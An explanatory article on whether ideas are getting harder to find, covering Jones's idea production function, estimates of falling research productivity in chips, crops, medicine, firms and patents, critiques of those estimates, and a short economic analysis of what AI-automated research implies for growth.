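# Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? Falling Research Productivity and AI-Automated Research

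## What research productivity is and what growth theory predicts from it

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If crop yields rise by the same percentage every year while the number of people breeding better seed doubles, research productivity has halved. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported steep declines in research productivity across industries, products and firms. Economists had argued since the 1990s about whether it is constant. The answer affects what research subsidies can achieve, what happens to growth when populations stop growing, and what to expect if AI systems take over research.

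The paper starts from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The identity is true by definition, so no data could refute it. It becomes useful if we also assume, as many growth models do, that research productivity is constant. Growth should then rise and fall with the number of researchers.

For a whole economy, the growth in question is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output rises 3.5% in a year, capital 3% and hours worked 1.5%, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour the rest. Capital and labour then each account for one percentage point of the growth, which leaves 1.5 points for TFP. Economists interpret this remainder as better technology, with some reservations, because it also includes anything else that raises output from the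 same inputs, such as talented people moving into jobs from which discrimination had kept them. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) tentatively attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of yearly US TFP growth since the 1950s to such changes, and calls the number very uncertain.

### Romer's equation and Jones's

An idea production function is an equation that links the growth of a technology to research effort and to the level the technology has already reached. Paul Romer wrote down the most influential one in 1990, in work that later won him a Nobel prize. He started from the fact that ideas are nonrival: a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. Write A for the level of technology and S (for "scientists") for the number of researchers. Romer's equation is then

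growth rate of A = α × S

where α is a constant. A fixed staff of researchers can keep exponential growth going for ever. If a thousand people raise productivity by 2% this year, a thousand people will also raise it by 2% a century from now, when 2% is a much bigger step. It follows that a government which permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat that policy result and constant research productivity as equivalent statements, and make them the hypothesis to test.

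Charles Jones, later one of the paper's four authors, had seen the difficulty in 1995. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. On Romer's equation growth should have risen about fivefold, and nothing of the sort happened. Jones's remedy was to let research productivity depend on how far the technology has already come. In its general form the equation reads

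growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

As before, A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. A 1% higher level of technology lowers research productivity by β%. The parallelization exponent, λ, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1% at a given moment. It is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling the team less than doubles progress. When β is zero and λ is one, the equation reduces to Romer's.

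Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main calculations, partly because there is no consensus on its value and partly because a gradual expansion of research should cause less duplication than a sudden one. They also check the results at λ = 3/4. A lower λ shrinks the measured fall in research productivity, but only a very low value would remove it.

Defenders of constant research productivity could explain why national research effort was rising sharply while growth stayed flat. A growing economy might spread its researchers over more products, so that each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same pace. National statistics can't rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues measured research effort product by product and firm by firm.

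### What counts as a researcher, and as an idea

Most data on research record spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire, which they call the effective number of researchers. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, since the money also buys equipment and materials.

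The test works only if research spending is divided by wages rather than by consumer prices. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people at $50,000 each and improves its product by 2% a year. A generation later, the economy is twice as rich and wages have doubled. The same 100 people still produce 2% a year, but they cost $10 million instead of $5 million. Growth per dollar has halved, even if consumer prices have not changed, although research has not become harder. Growth per effective researcher is unchanged, as it should be if Romer's equation holds. Dividing by wages also partly accounts for talent, because if later recruits are less able and earn less, they add less to measured effort.

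Its weak spot is the choice of wage. The main series is the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. If so, the wage of a graduate of constant ability has risen faster than the series, and the measure overstates the growth of research effort. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this, and separately try output per person in place of the wage. These alternatives give estimates of β for the US economy of 2.5 and 2.6, substantially lower than the published 3.1 but still far above zero.

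Ideas are harder to count than researchers, so Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Going from 100 bushels an acre to 101 counts the same as going from 200 to 202. By this measure, a plant breeder who adds one bushel an acre every year is becoming less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether proportional growth should be the benchmark.

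Growth theory calls for measuring research productivity as the percentage gain in technology per researcher, because the claim under test is that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Measuring the absolute gain instead would change the conclusion when β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, doubling the technology lowers the percentage gain per researcher by 13% but raises the absolute gain by 74%, so someone counting transistors would conclude that ideas were getting easier to find. When β is above 1, both measures fall. At β = 3.1, for example, the percentage gain falls by 88% and the absolute gain by 77%.

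### Why falling research productivity is compatible with steady growth

If β is above zero, growth can still be steady, provided that research effort keeps rising. Take λ = 1. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the right-hand side of Jones's equation must stay constant too, so the rise in S has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. That second term shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel when

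growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, which holds that steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. For other values of λ, A grows r times as fast as S. Here r = λ/β is the returns to research, the long-run percentage gain in a technology from 1% more research effort.

US research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. Dividing that rate by 3.1 gives technology growth of about 1.4% a year. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, by the same formula technology would grow by about 0.3% a year.

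Research productivity falls along both of these paths, and it falls faster on the one with higher growth. When growth is steady, research productivity must decline at exactly the rate at which research effort rises, which is 4.3% a year in the first case and 1% in the second. So a rapid fall in research productivity doesn't by itself show that growth is about to end, and may only mean that a field is hiring quickly. Stagnation becomes a risk when the number of researchers stops growing. If that happened today, with growth at 1.4% and β at 3.1, growth would halve in about 23 years and halve again in the 46 years after that, though it would never quite reach zero.

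In this theory, a research subsidy can permanently raise the level of technology but not its growth rate, and the size and duration of its effects depend heavily on β. Suppose a subsidy permanently doubles the share of people who do research, in an economy whose technology had been growing at 1% a year. Growth jumps to 2% and then drifts back to 1%. Jones calculates that it gets halfway back in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2. Compared with its path without the subsidy, technology eventually ends up 26% higher in the first case and 32 times as high in the second. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, also find that a subsidy cannot permanently raise growth, using a model that adds physical capital and lets knowledge go out of date. If existing knowledge hampers new discovery strongly enough, the economy in their model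 may swing between periods of high and low innovation instead of settling down. They present the parameter values behind the more complex swings as a theoretical stress test, not as a description of any actual economy.

The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and ultimately on population growth, because the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%. Better education helps, but Jones argues that it cannot replace growth in the number of researchers, because giving every researcher 20 years of schooling raises their productivity by a fixed amount that does not keep compounding. He estimates that population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. More than 80% came from sources that must eventually level off, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.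 This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that takes the value of r, about one third, as given.

A shrinking population is worse for growth than a constant one. With λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that A raised to the power β increases each year by an amount proportional to that year's research, so the level of technology depends on the total research done over time. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to no more than a hundred years' worth at today's rate. Technology then approaches a ceiling, which is about 70% above today's level if growth starts at 1.4% a year and β is 3.1.

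### When the technology does the research

All of this assumes that researchers are people, whose numbers depend on births, schooling and budgets. Now let the technology do the research. The simplest case is software that improves software: if a program becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many copies of it, and research effort doubles without anybody being born or hired. In Jones's equation S then rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of S gives

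growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β (r > 1), stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each improvement enlarges the research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find, and the two exponents determine which effect is larger.

With λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.74 when β = 0.2, leaves it unchanged when β = 1, and multiplies it by about 0.23 when β = 3.1. The table shows how this effect compounds for a technology whose first doubling takes ten years.

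| β | Growth rate after one doubling | Years for the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.74 | 10, 5.7, 3.3 |
| 1 | × 1 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 3.1 | × 0.23 | 10, 43, 184 |

In the top row, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23.5 years. Economists call this explosive growth in the strictest sense. No real technology can become infinite, so some part of the equation would have to stop holding first. In the bottom row, the technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly, even though the number of humans does not limit the supply of researchers.

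Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's equation to AI and distinguish the same outcomes, calling the slowing case "fizzling out". They separate two feedback loops. The first exists even when people do all the research, because the level of technology affects how easy the next step is. This loop alone could speed up growth only if β were negative, so that each advance made the next percentage gain easier. The second loop appears when AI contributes to the research, and it makes acceleration possible even with a positive β.

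Full automation is therefore not enough to guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Bottlenecks matter because the exponents can change. If the software can do only part of the research, or needs scarce hardware to run its experiments, extra copies add less and less, and an acceleration that has begun can stop.

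The calculation also assumes that the technology doing the research is the same one being improved, and models with several technologies drop this assumption. It still shows that the result depends heavily on which β applies, since the estimates for chips and for the whole US economy fall on opposite sides of 1.

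## Evidence from chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in the whole US economy, computer chips, four crops, new drugs and three categories of disease. The table gives the results. Where a cell has two numbers, they are in the same order as the two research measures in that row. The crop values of β come from Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper.

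| Progress in | Research measure | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | Investment in intellectual property | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | 3.1 |
| Chips (transistor density) | Chip industry R&D | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | 0.2 |
| Corn (yield per acre) | Seed research / seed and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 23× / 5.3× | 52× / 12× | 7.2 / 4.5 |
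| Soybeans (yield per acre) | Same | 1969–2009 | 23× / 7.3× | 19× / 5.8× | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton (yield per acre) | Same | 1969–2009 | 11× / 1.7× | 3.8× / *rose* 1.7× | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat (yield per acre) | Same | 1969–2009 | 6.1× / 2.0× | 12× / 3.8× | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| New drugs (approvals) | Drug industry R&D | 1970–2015 | 15× | 4.9× | – |
| All cancers (years of life saved) | Publications / clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 3.5× / 14× | 1.2× / 4.8× | – |
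| Breast cancer (years of life saved) | Same | 1975–2006 | 5.9× / 16× | 8.2× / 23× | – |
| Heart disease (years of life saved) | Same | 1968–2011 | 5.1× / 24× | 5.3× / 25× | – |

The medical rows have no β because their output is a count of drugs or years, not a percentage growth rate.

For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is based on investment in intellectual property, as recorded in the national accounts. Most of this is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. Research productivity fell 41-fold because effort rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth slowed by a factor of 1.8. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, dispute what this fall means, but they find one of almost the same size in their own data, 38-fold between 1935 and 2005.

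The economy-wide figure matters because research on every existing product could run into diminishing returns while new products, such as semiconductors and gene editing, kept growth going. In that case, growth would have risen along with total research, but it did not. Bloom and colleagues concede that this argument would fail if all the extra researchers had gone into improving existing products, leaving a constant number to invent new ones. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model that explains why a growing population would divide its researchers that way.

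### Chips: a fast fall with weak diminishing returns

Bloom and colleagues measure research output for chips using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this as constant growth of 35% a year, so research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort rises. They estimate that effort from the research budgets of some 30 chip firms and their equipment suppliers, and use patents to estimate the share of a diversified firm's research that concerned semiconductors.

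The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. It is a factor of 8 under a narrow definition, 26 under a broad one that gives less weight to conglomerates, and 347 for Intel alone. Intel was only three years old in 1971, so its figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The blog Nintil raised the possibility that Intel, by far the largest spender, had become worse at research. When it counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, Nintil still found that effective research rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, a faster yearly rise than in the main estimate.

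Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, where it fell by 5.1%. Yet chips have the lowest positive β in the table. The explanation is that β compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made over the same period:

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of the technology

For chips this ratio is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Transistor density doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, and each doubling only slightly increased the research needed for the next. Technology in the whole economy did not quite double twice between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell much further with each doubling. Research productivity in chips therefore fell rapidly because companies hired researchers rapidly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies found the extra researchers worth paying for because so many industries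 use chips that demand for better ones grew quickly.

The β for chips stays low under different counts of research, at 0.14 with the narrow definition and 0.39 with Intel alone. It is more sensitive to how output is measured. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, the technology grows half as fast and β doubles to 0.4. β would reach 1 only if usefulness grew by about 7% a year. Because β depends on the measure of output, its values for chips and for the economy are not directly comparable, even though both are dimensionless.

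### Crops and medicine

For crops, the output is the yield per acre on US farms. The narrow measure of research covers work on the seed itself, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds work on crop protection, such as better herbicides and pesticides. The broad measure arguably suits the output better, because pesticides raise yields too. Research productivity falls much less under the broad measure.

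Cotton is the exception in the table. Its yield growth nearly tripled between the start and end of the period, while broadly defined cotton research rose only 1.7-fold, so growth per researcher went up. Corn's yield growth fell by more than half. These changes in yield growth are calculated by dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues argue against the claim that yields of other crops suffered because farmers moved onto poorer land. They note that the acreage of some crops shrank, that land quality would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast, and that state-level data give similar results.

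In medicine, Bloom and colleagues first count new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the US regulator has not approved before. The count gives a breakthrough and a marginal improvement equal weight. Their data on research spending come from an industry survey that leaves out what foreign companies spend abroad. In the published text, they report that research effort rose ninefold, but the growth rate they give, 6% a year, compounds to about fifteenfold over 45 years, the same figure as on their 2018 slides.

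For diseases, they estimate how much longer people live because fewer die of a particular illness:

years of life saved = share of deaths from the disease × remaining life expectancy × percentage fall in its death rate

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity for a disease by dividing the years of life gained from lower death rates by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or by the number that report clinical trials. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of all deaths and people have 30 years left on average, a 1% fall in its death rate adds 0.075 years of life per person, or 75 years per 1,000 people.

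For cancer as a whole, the result depends heavily on whether research is measured by publications or by trials. Years of life saved per publication barely fell, while years saved per trial fell almost fivefold. Cancer research productivity rose considerably from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined, so a later starting date would show a steeper fall. The medical measurements are the weakest of the set, because academics may now write more papers for the same amount of work and because death rates also respond to factors other than research, such as smoking.

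Bloom and colleagues chose cases for which they could measure both output and research effort. They considered the price of light, solar panels, aircraft speed, internal combustion engines and the cost of sequencing a human genome, but could not measure the research effort for these. The sample therefore leans towards mature technologies with long records. If new fields often get easier before they get harder, as cancer research did, the sample will miss many of the early years, when research was getting easier.

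### Is TFP the wrong measure of innovation?

The writer Alexey Guzey, and separately the economist Tyler Cowen with Ben Southwood, have questioned TFP as a measure of innovation. TFP reflects more than technology, and free online services may hardly show up in it.

For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have had to rise 23-fold along with research effort. Starting from 1.5% a year, roughly the long-run average, it would have reached about 35%, and nobody thinks the statistics miss that much. An error of constant size would not explain the measured decline either, because true growth would still be roughly flat while research effort kept rising. Bloom and colleagues write that the true growth rate would have to double every 10 to 15 years.

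Better measurement might still remove the smaller factor of 1.8, which comes from slower growth, but there is evidence against this for recent years. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* reports that the slowdown appeared in dozens of countries and that its size was unrelated to how much information technology they produced or used. The missing output in the United States was at least $2.7 trillion, and the largest estimate of the unmeasured benefits of internet-linked technologies was less than a third of that.

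The objection casts much more doubt on the size of β, which growth models take from this trend, than on the trend's direction. If true TFP growth had been one percentage point higher every year, research productivity would still have fallen more than 30-fold, but β would drop from 3.1 to below 2. The chip, crop and medical results in the table do not use TFP.

### Percentages or absolute gains

Another criticism accepts the data but measures productivity growth in absolute amounts rather than percentages. By that measure, US productivity growth has not slowed. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US TFP from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict the following decades. The straight line's predictions were much more accurate. With the 1947 level set to 1, TFP rose by about 0.0245 every year, so the percentage growth rate fell from about 2.5%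 to about 0.9%. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

But the number of researchers needed for each step rose. US technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so while percentage growth per researcher fell 41-fold, absolute gains per researcher fell about 13-fold. In Jones's equation, steps of equal size would imply a β of 1 if the number of researchers had been constant. Because that number grew, β must be above 1. Philippon also finds that the steps became larger in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so the path of technology bends upwards over several centuries.

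Crop yields have only about doubled since 1960, so measuring their growth in bushels instead of percentages roughly halves the falls in research productivity shown in the table. Productivity still falls in every case, although the smallest fall, for wheat under the broad definition, shrinks to about twofold. The medical results already use absolute gains.

For chips, whether research productivity has risen or fallen depends on whether we measure progress in absolute or percentage terms. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each effective researcher added over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. This number is hard to interpret because absolute gains depend on how we express the technology. If the cost of a transistor halves from a dollar to 50 cents and then to 25, the second gain is smaller than the first, but it is larger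 if we count transistors per dollar. Counting halvings of cost or doublings of transistors per dollar gives the same answer, which is a good reason to prefer percentages for chips.

Nintil accepts exponential growth as a reasonable description of Moore's law but notes that other technologies improve linearly, and some faster than exponentially for a time. In its view, no plausible choice of firms or price index would make research productivity in chips constant. Perhaps steady scientific progress has always needed ever more effort, and the models in which constant effort is enough were wrong. This is close to semi-endogenous growth theory, though Nintil also asks why better tools would not make up for harder problems.

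### Slow research and knowledge that wears out

Alston and Pardey object that Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth in the same year or, for farming, over the next five years. In the standard models of agricultural research, a project starts to affect productivity only after a delay, has its largest effect many years later, and stops mattering after 35 to 50 years, as pests adapt and newer varieties replace old ones. Productivity in these models depends on a stock of knowledge that research adds to and obsolescence reduces.

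If research effort grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay between research and its payoff does not change how fast research productivity falls. Suppose research takes 20 years to pay off and effort grows by 4.3% a year. Then we should divide today's growth by the effort of 20 years ago, which was about 42% of today's. This makes research productivity about 2.4 times as high at every date but leaves its rate of decline unchanged. The delay matters only if effort used to grow at a different rate, as it did for wheat, where accounting for the delay makes the rise in effort larger. Alston and Pardey's figures show annual inflation-adjusted spending on wheat breeding rising from under $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the later 2010s. Their stock of wheat knowledge grew nearly fivefold, because spending had been much lower before 1970.

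The two sides are also closer in theory than their titles suggest. In the simplest version of the stock model, productivity A is proportional to K^θ, where K is the stock of knowledge and θ is the percentage gain in productivity from a 1% larger stock. If a fraction δ of the stock goes out of date each year and research S adds to it, then

growth rate of A = θ × (S/K − δ)

Since K is proportional to A^(1/θ), S/K is proportional to S × A^(−1/θ). This gives Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 1/θ, less a constant loss. For US farming, Alston and Pardey report estimates of θ of around 0.3, which would make β about 3.3. They call research productivity constant because θ and the delays do not change, whereas Bloom and colleagues would say it falls as the stock grows. Alston and Pardey also report that a model in which constant research yields constant percentage growth fits the farm data badly.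 They attribute this model to Bloom and colleagues, who in fact set out to reject it.

If research stops growing, obsolescence causes growth to end rather than slow down for ever, because the stock of ideas eventually becomes so large that all research goes into replacing what is lost.

It also means that yield growth understates what researchers achieve, since some of them work to prevent losses. Suppose corn yields would fall by 1% a year without this maintenance research. Yield growth of 2% then reflects a total gain of 3%. Corn research under the broad definition rose 5.3-fold, so constant research productivity would require a total gain of about 16% a year. With yields still growing by 2%, maintenance research would have to be preventing losses of 14% a year from pests, disease and changes in climate. For wheat, where broad research only doubled, the same calculation gives losses of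 4% a year, which is still large but easier to imagine.

Alston and Pardey's best direct evidence also comes from wheat. The number of new varieties reaching US farms rose from about four a year in the 1920s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. Relative to the stock of knowledge, the flow of new varieties fell until the early 1990s and has risen since about 2000. But more new varieties do not necessarily mean higher yields, which Alston and Pardey acknowledge grew only linearly. Farmers may have gained varieties better suited to local conditions, or they may have needed to replace varieties more often.

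Their count of scientists is harder to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' estimates. It shows about 200 wheat breeders throughout the period since 1970, although the private part of the count is based on the assumption that companies spend as much per scientist as public institutions do. A constant number of breeders adding a constant number of bushels would put β for wheat near 1, far below the 3.7 or 6.8 in the table.

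Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies that found the financial returns to agricultural research are as high as ever. Returns can stay high while percentage growth per researcher falls, because a 1% gain is worth more on a larger harvest and so can cover the wages of more researchers.

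## Evidence from firm accounts and patents

Chips, crops and medicines may be unusual cases, and totals for the whole economy can mislead when the number of product lines grows. If the number of lines triples, and each keeps 100 researchers and improves by 2% a year, total research triples even though research has not become harder in any line. In the late 1990s Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and other economists built growth models on this possibility. Economists can use company accounts to test, across many industries, whether firms need more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. The test is imperfect, since a single firm can also add product lines.

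### Growth per researcher inside firms

Bloom and colleagues studied listed firms using Compustat, a database of company accounts. They measured a firm's output of ideas by the growth of its sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average across their samples, or about 15-fold over three decades.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" includes a firm only if it had at least three years of growth figures in a decade, grew on average during that decade, and appeared in two consecutive decades. It also drops 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. When growth is measured by sales, only 469 of the 15,128 firms that reported research spending met these conditions for three decades. Research productivity rose in 12% of the 469. Requiring positive growth excludes firms whose growth collapsed, but also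 firms that recovered from a bad decade, so it could bias the average change in research productivity either way.

A second dataset links the Census of Manufactures for 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 to official research surveys. It includes private firms and the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. In this sample of about 1,300 firms, with roughly two observations each, research productivity fell by about 8% a year.

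The choice of wage series makes little difference. With either alternative series, research productivity over three decades still falls by about 10% a year when growth is measured by sales and 8% when it is measured by stock-market value. The choice of growth measure matters much more, with declines of 13% to 14% a year for employment but only 3% to 4% for sales per worker.

Firm ageing could produce part of the decline. Companies often list their shares while they are growing fast. As they mature, growth slows and research departments expand, so growth per researcher falls at each firm. Because new firms replace old ones, research productivity across all firms could still stay constant, just as a town's average age can stay constant while every resident gets older. But the calculation includes only firms that appear in consecutive decades, so new firms enter it only after they have aged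 too.

Firm size raises a similar problem. The estimates for the 469 firms imply that their sales grew by about 10% a year after inflation. A firm that always spends the same share of its sales on research will expand its research staff nearly as fast as its sales grow. If its percentage growth holds steady, its measured research productivity then falls by nearly 10% a year and β is close to 1, which matches the estimate of 1.0 from sales. Firms that add products and researchers at similar rates could therefore account for much of this result, so the objection about product lines remains unanswered.

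*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeated the firm-level calculation for Germany and China. German research productivity fell by between 2.4% and 7.8% a year, depending on the measure, with an average of 5.2%. That average is almost the same as the rate for the whole US economy, so the US decline may not be just a return to normal after unusually fast postwar growth.

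The German figures also show how much of the fall in research productivity comes from slower growth and how much from rising effort. With sales as the measure, effort rose by 3.8% a year and research productivity fell by 7.8%, so about half of the fall comes from slowing sales growth, as would be expected of ageing firms. But among the 230 firms with data on sales of new products, effort rose by 4.9% a year and research productivity fell by only 3.7%. Growth in those sales sped up slightly, so the whole decline came from rising effort.

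In China, listed firms increased their research effort by 21% to 24% a year, faster than any firm's growth rate could rise for long, and research productivity fell by 15% to 29%. Between the early and late 2010s, the decline slowed to 7.3% a year.

Census records cover all private employers outside farming, so they do not leave out new firms. In these records, sales per worker have grown at a roughly constant rate since 1977, while inflation-adjusted research spending has about tripled. Growth per unit of research has therefore fallen by about two-thirds in four decades, far less than it fell inside listed firms.

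### Counting patents instead

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) report the threefold fall in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, but they dispute what it means. They examine the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth, using US patents matched to the census records of firms from 1977 to 2021.

A fall in patents per researcher helped inspire the early models of diminishing returns. Fort and colleagues find the same fall among listed firms. Across all the firms in the official research surveys, however, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Listed firms have become a poorer guide because their share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from 78% to 30%. The surveys began to sample many more firms in 1992, so part of the rise may reflect a different mix of firms.

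Adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of graduate wages is the cautious choice, because it makes patents per unit of research look lower when wages rise faster than prices.

Fort and colleagues then estimate how a firm's patenting changes when it does more research. They use six measures of research because surveys of research spending over-represent large manufacturers. The three measures of output are patents granted, citations from other firms' patents within five years, and breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The table gives the percentage rise in each output that accompanies 1% more research. The first number in each cell covers 1977–81, and the second covers 2012–16 for patents granted and 2007–11 for citations and breakthrough patents.

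| Research measure | Patents | Citations | Breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms: research spending | 0.26, 0.51 | 0.31, 0.43 | 0.16, 0.38 |
| All firms: pay in professional and management offices | 0.26, 0.39 | 0.27, 0.29 | 0.21, 0.33 |
| All firms: pay in research laboratories | 0.09, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.14, 0.10 |
| All firms: total pay | 0.46, 0.62 | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.76 |
| Listed firms: research spending | 0.37, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.55 |
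| Listed firms: selling and administrative costs | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.46, 0.72 |

In most rows the response is flat or rising. These estimates compare each firm with itself over time, so firms that are always good at research do not drive them. To allow for delays, they also use a stock of past research that loses 15% of its value each year. They do not prove that research caused the patents, since a new opportunity might lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more.

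A stronger response concerns what extra research achieves at a given moment, so it is closer to λ than to β and does not show that ideas remain easy to find. If the growing stock of knowledge makes research harder for everyone, the effect should appear in the part of patenting that is common to all firms and that their own research does not explain. Fort and colleagues find a statistically significant long-run decline in this part in only two of 18 combinations of research measure and output. But one of the two is the most direct comparison, patents against research spending, where patents grew much less than spending alone would predict. Fort and colleagues accept this as some support for the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. Citations show no such shortfall, and breakthroughs show one only in the second half of the period.

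### From patents to growth

In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. The growth in sales per worker that patents do not account for rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Fort and colleagues also estimate how much factors other than patents and employment contributed to growth in total sales. These factors added 4 to 8 points in most five-year periods between 1982 and 2007, but their contribution was slightly negative in the following decade.

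Firms' own patents, by contrast, predicted between 1 and 4 points of sales growth in every five-year period, or 27% of the total over forty years. This fits poorly with the paper's title, because research spending nearly tripled while the growth that patents predict shows no upward trend. One reason is that these regressions relate sales growth to the percentage growth of the patent stock. Ten new patents enlarge a stock of 100 by 10% but a stock of 1,000 by only 1%, so more patents each year need not mean faster growth. Fort and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a firm's patent growth slows almost automatically after its first patent. They report that the national patent stock has grown faster, which does not suggest that ideas are running out.

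The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is partly about whether to measure absolute or percentage gains. If every patent adds the same absolute amount to technology, patents per researcher should rise when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1, as absolute gains per researcher do. Under that assumption, the patent data are evidence against the estimate of 3.1 for the US economy, but not against a β such as 0.5, at which percentage growth per researcher still falls.

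Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement. They noted in their working paper that patent statistics fit this definition for most of the twentieth century. If patents still fit it, the later rise in patenting should have brought faster growth.

A patent may also indicate less innovation than it did before the surge in US patenting that began in the late 1980s. Measuring citations or breakthroughs instead only partly solves this problem. Citations per research dollar rose steadily before flattening in the last decade of data. Excluding firms' citations of their own patents removes some of the effect of defensive patenting, but citations can still rise because there are more patents to cite earlier ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell sharply, but still ended above their starting level. However, the breakthrough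 score subtracts each year's average, so it could miss a decline in quality that affected all patents equally.

Fort and colleagues argue that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, but it strengthened. This is good evidence against a large increase in worthless patents, though a link based on percentage growth can hold even if each additional patent contributes less.

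### Scarcer ideas or weaker markets

An essay in Asterisk argues that markets are at fault. If plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate even though research was as fruitful as ever. The essay cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who trace most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging firms' failure to catch up with leaders. Finally, it reports that an earlier version of Fort and colleagues' paper found that the average patent's stock-market value fell even as breakthroughs per research dollar rose.

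Competition between firms could also explain why patents help individual firms more than they help the economy. When a firm patents a better product and takes customers from a rival, its sales per worker rise, but part of its gain is the rival's loss. Large firms may also use patents to keep competitors out. Firms with at least 10,000 workers produced about 70% of breakthroughs in the late 1970s, under 60% in the 1990s and nearly 70% again in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues suggest that the rebound might reflect such exclusion, but they measure neither exclusion nor how much firms learn from one another. Their sales figures cover only US establishments, so they miss some of the returns when an American firm designs a product at home and manufactures it abroad.

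Weaker competition or slower diffusion of knowledge is a better explanation for slow growth since the early 2000s than for the long fall in research productivity. In Bloom and colleagues' working paper, research productivity for the US economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 after the 1980s. The decline in the spread of knowledge that Akcigit and Ates find after 1980 therefore came too late to explain most of the fall. Market share also can't explain why each doubling of transistor density took more research. Diminishing returns could explain the long trend, while weaker competition or slower diffusion explains the recent slowdown.

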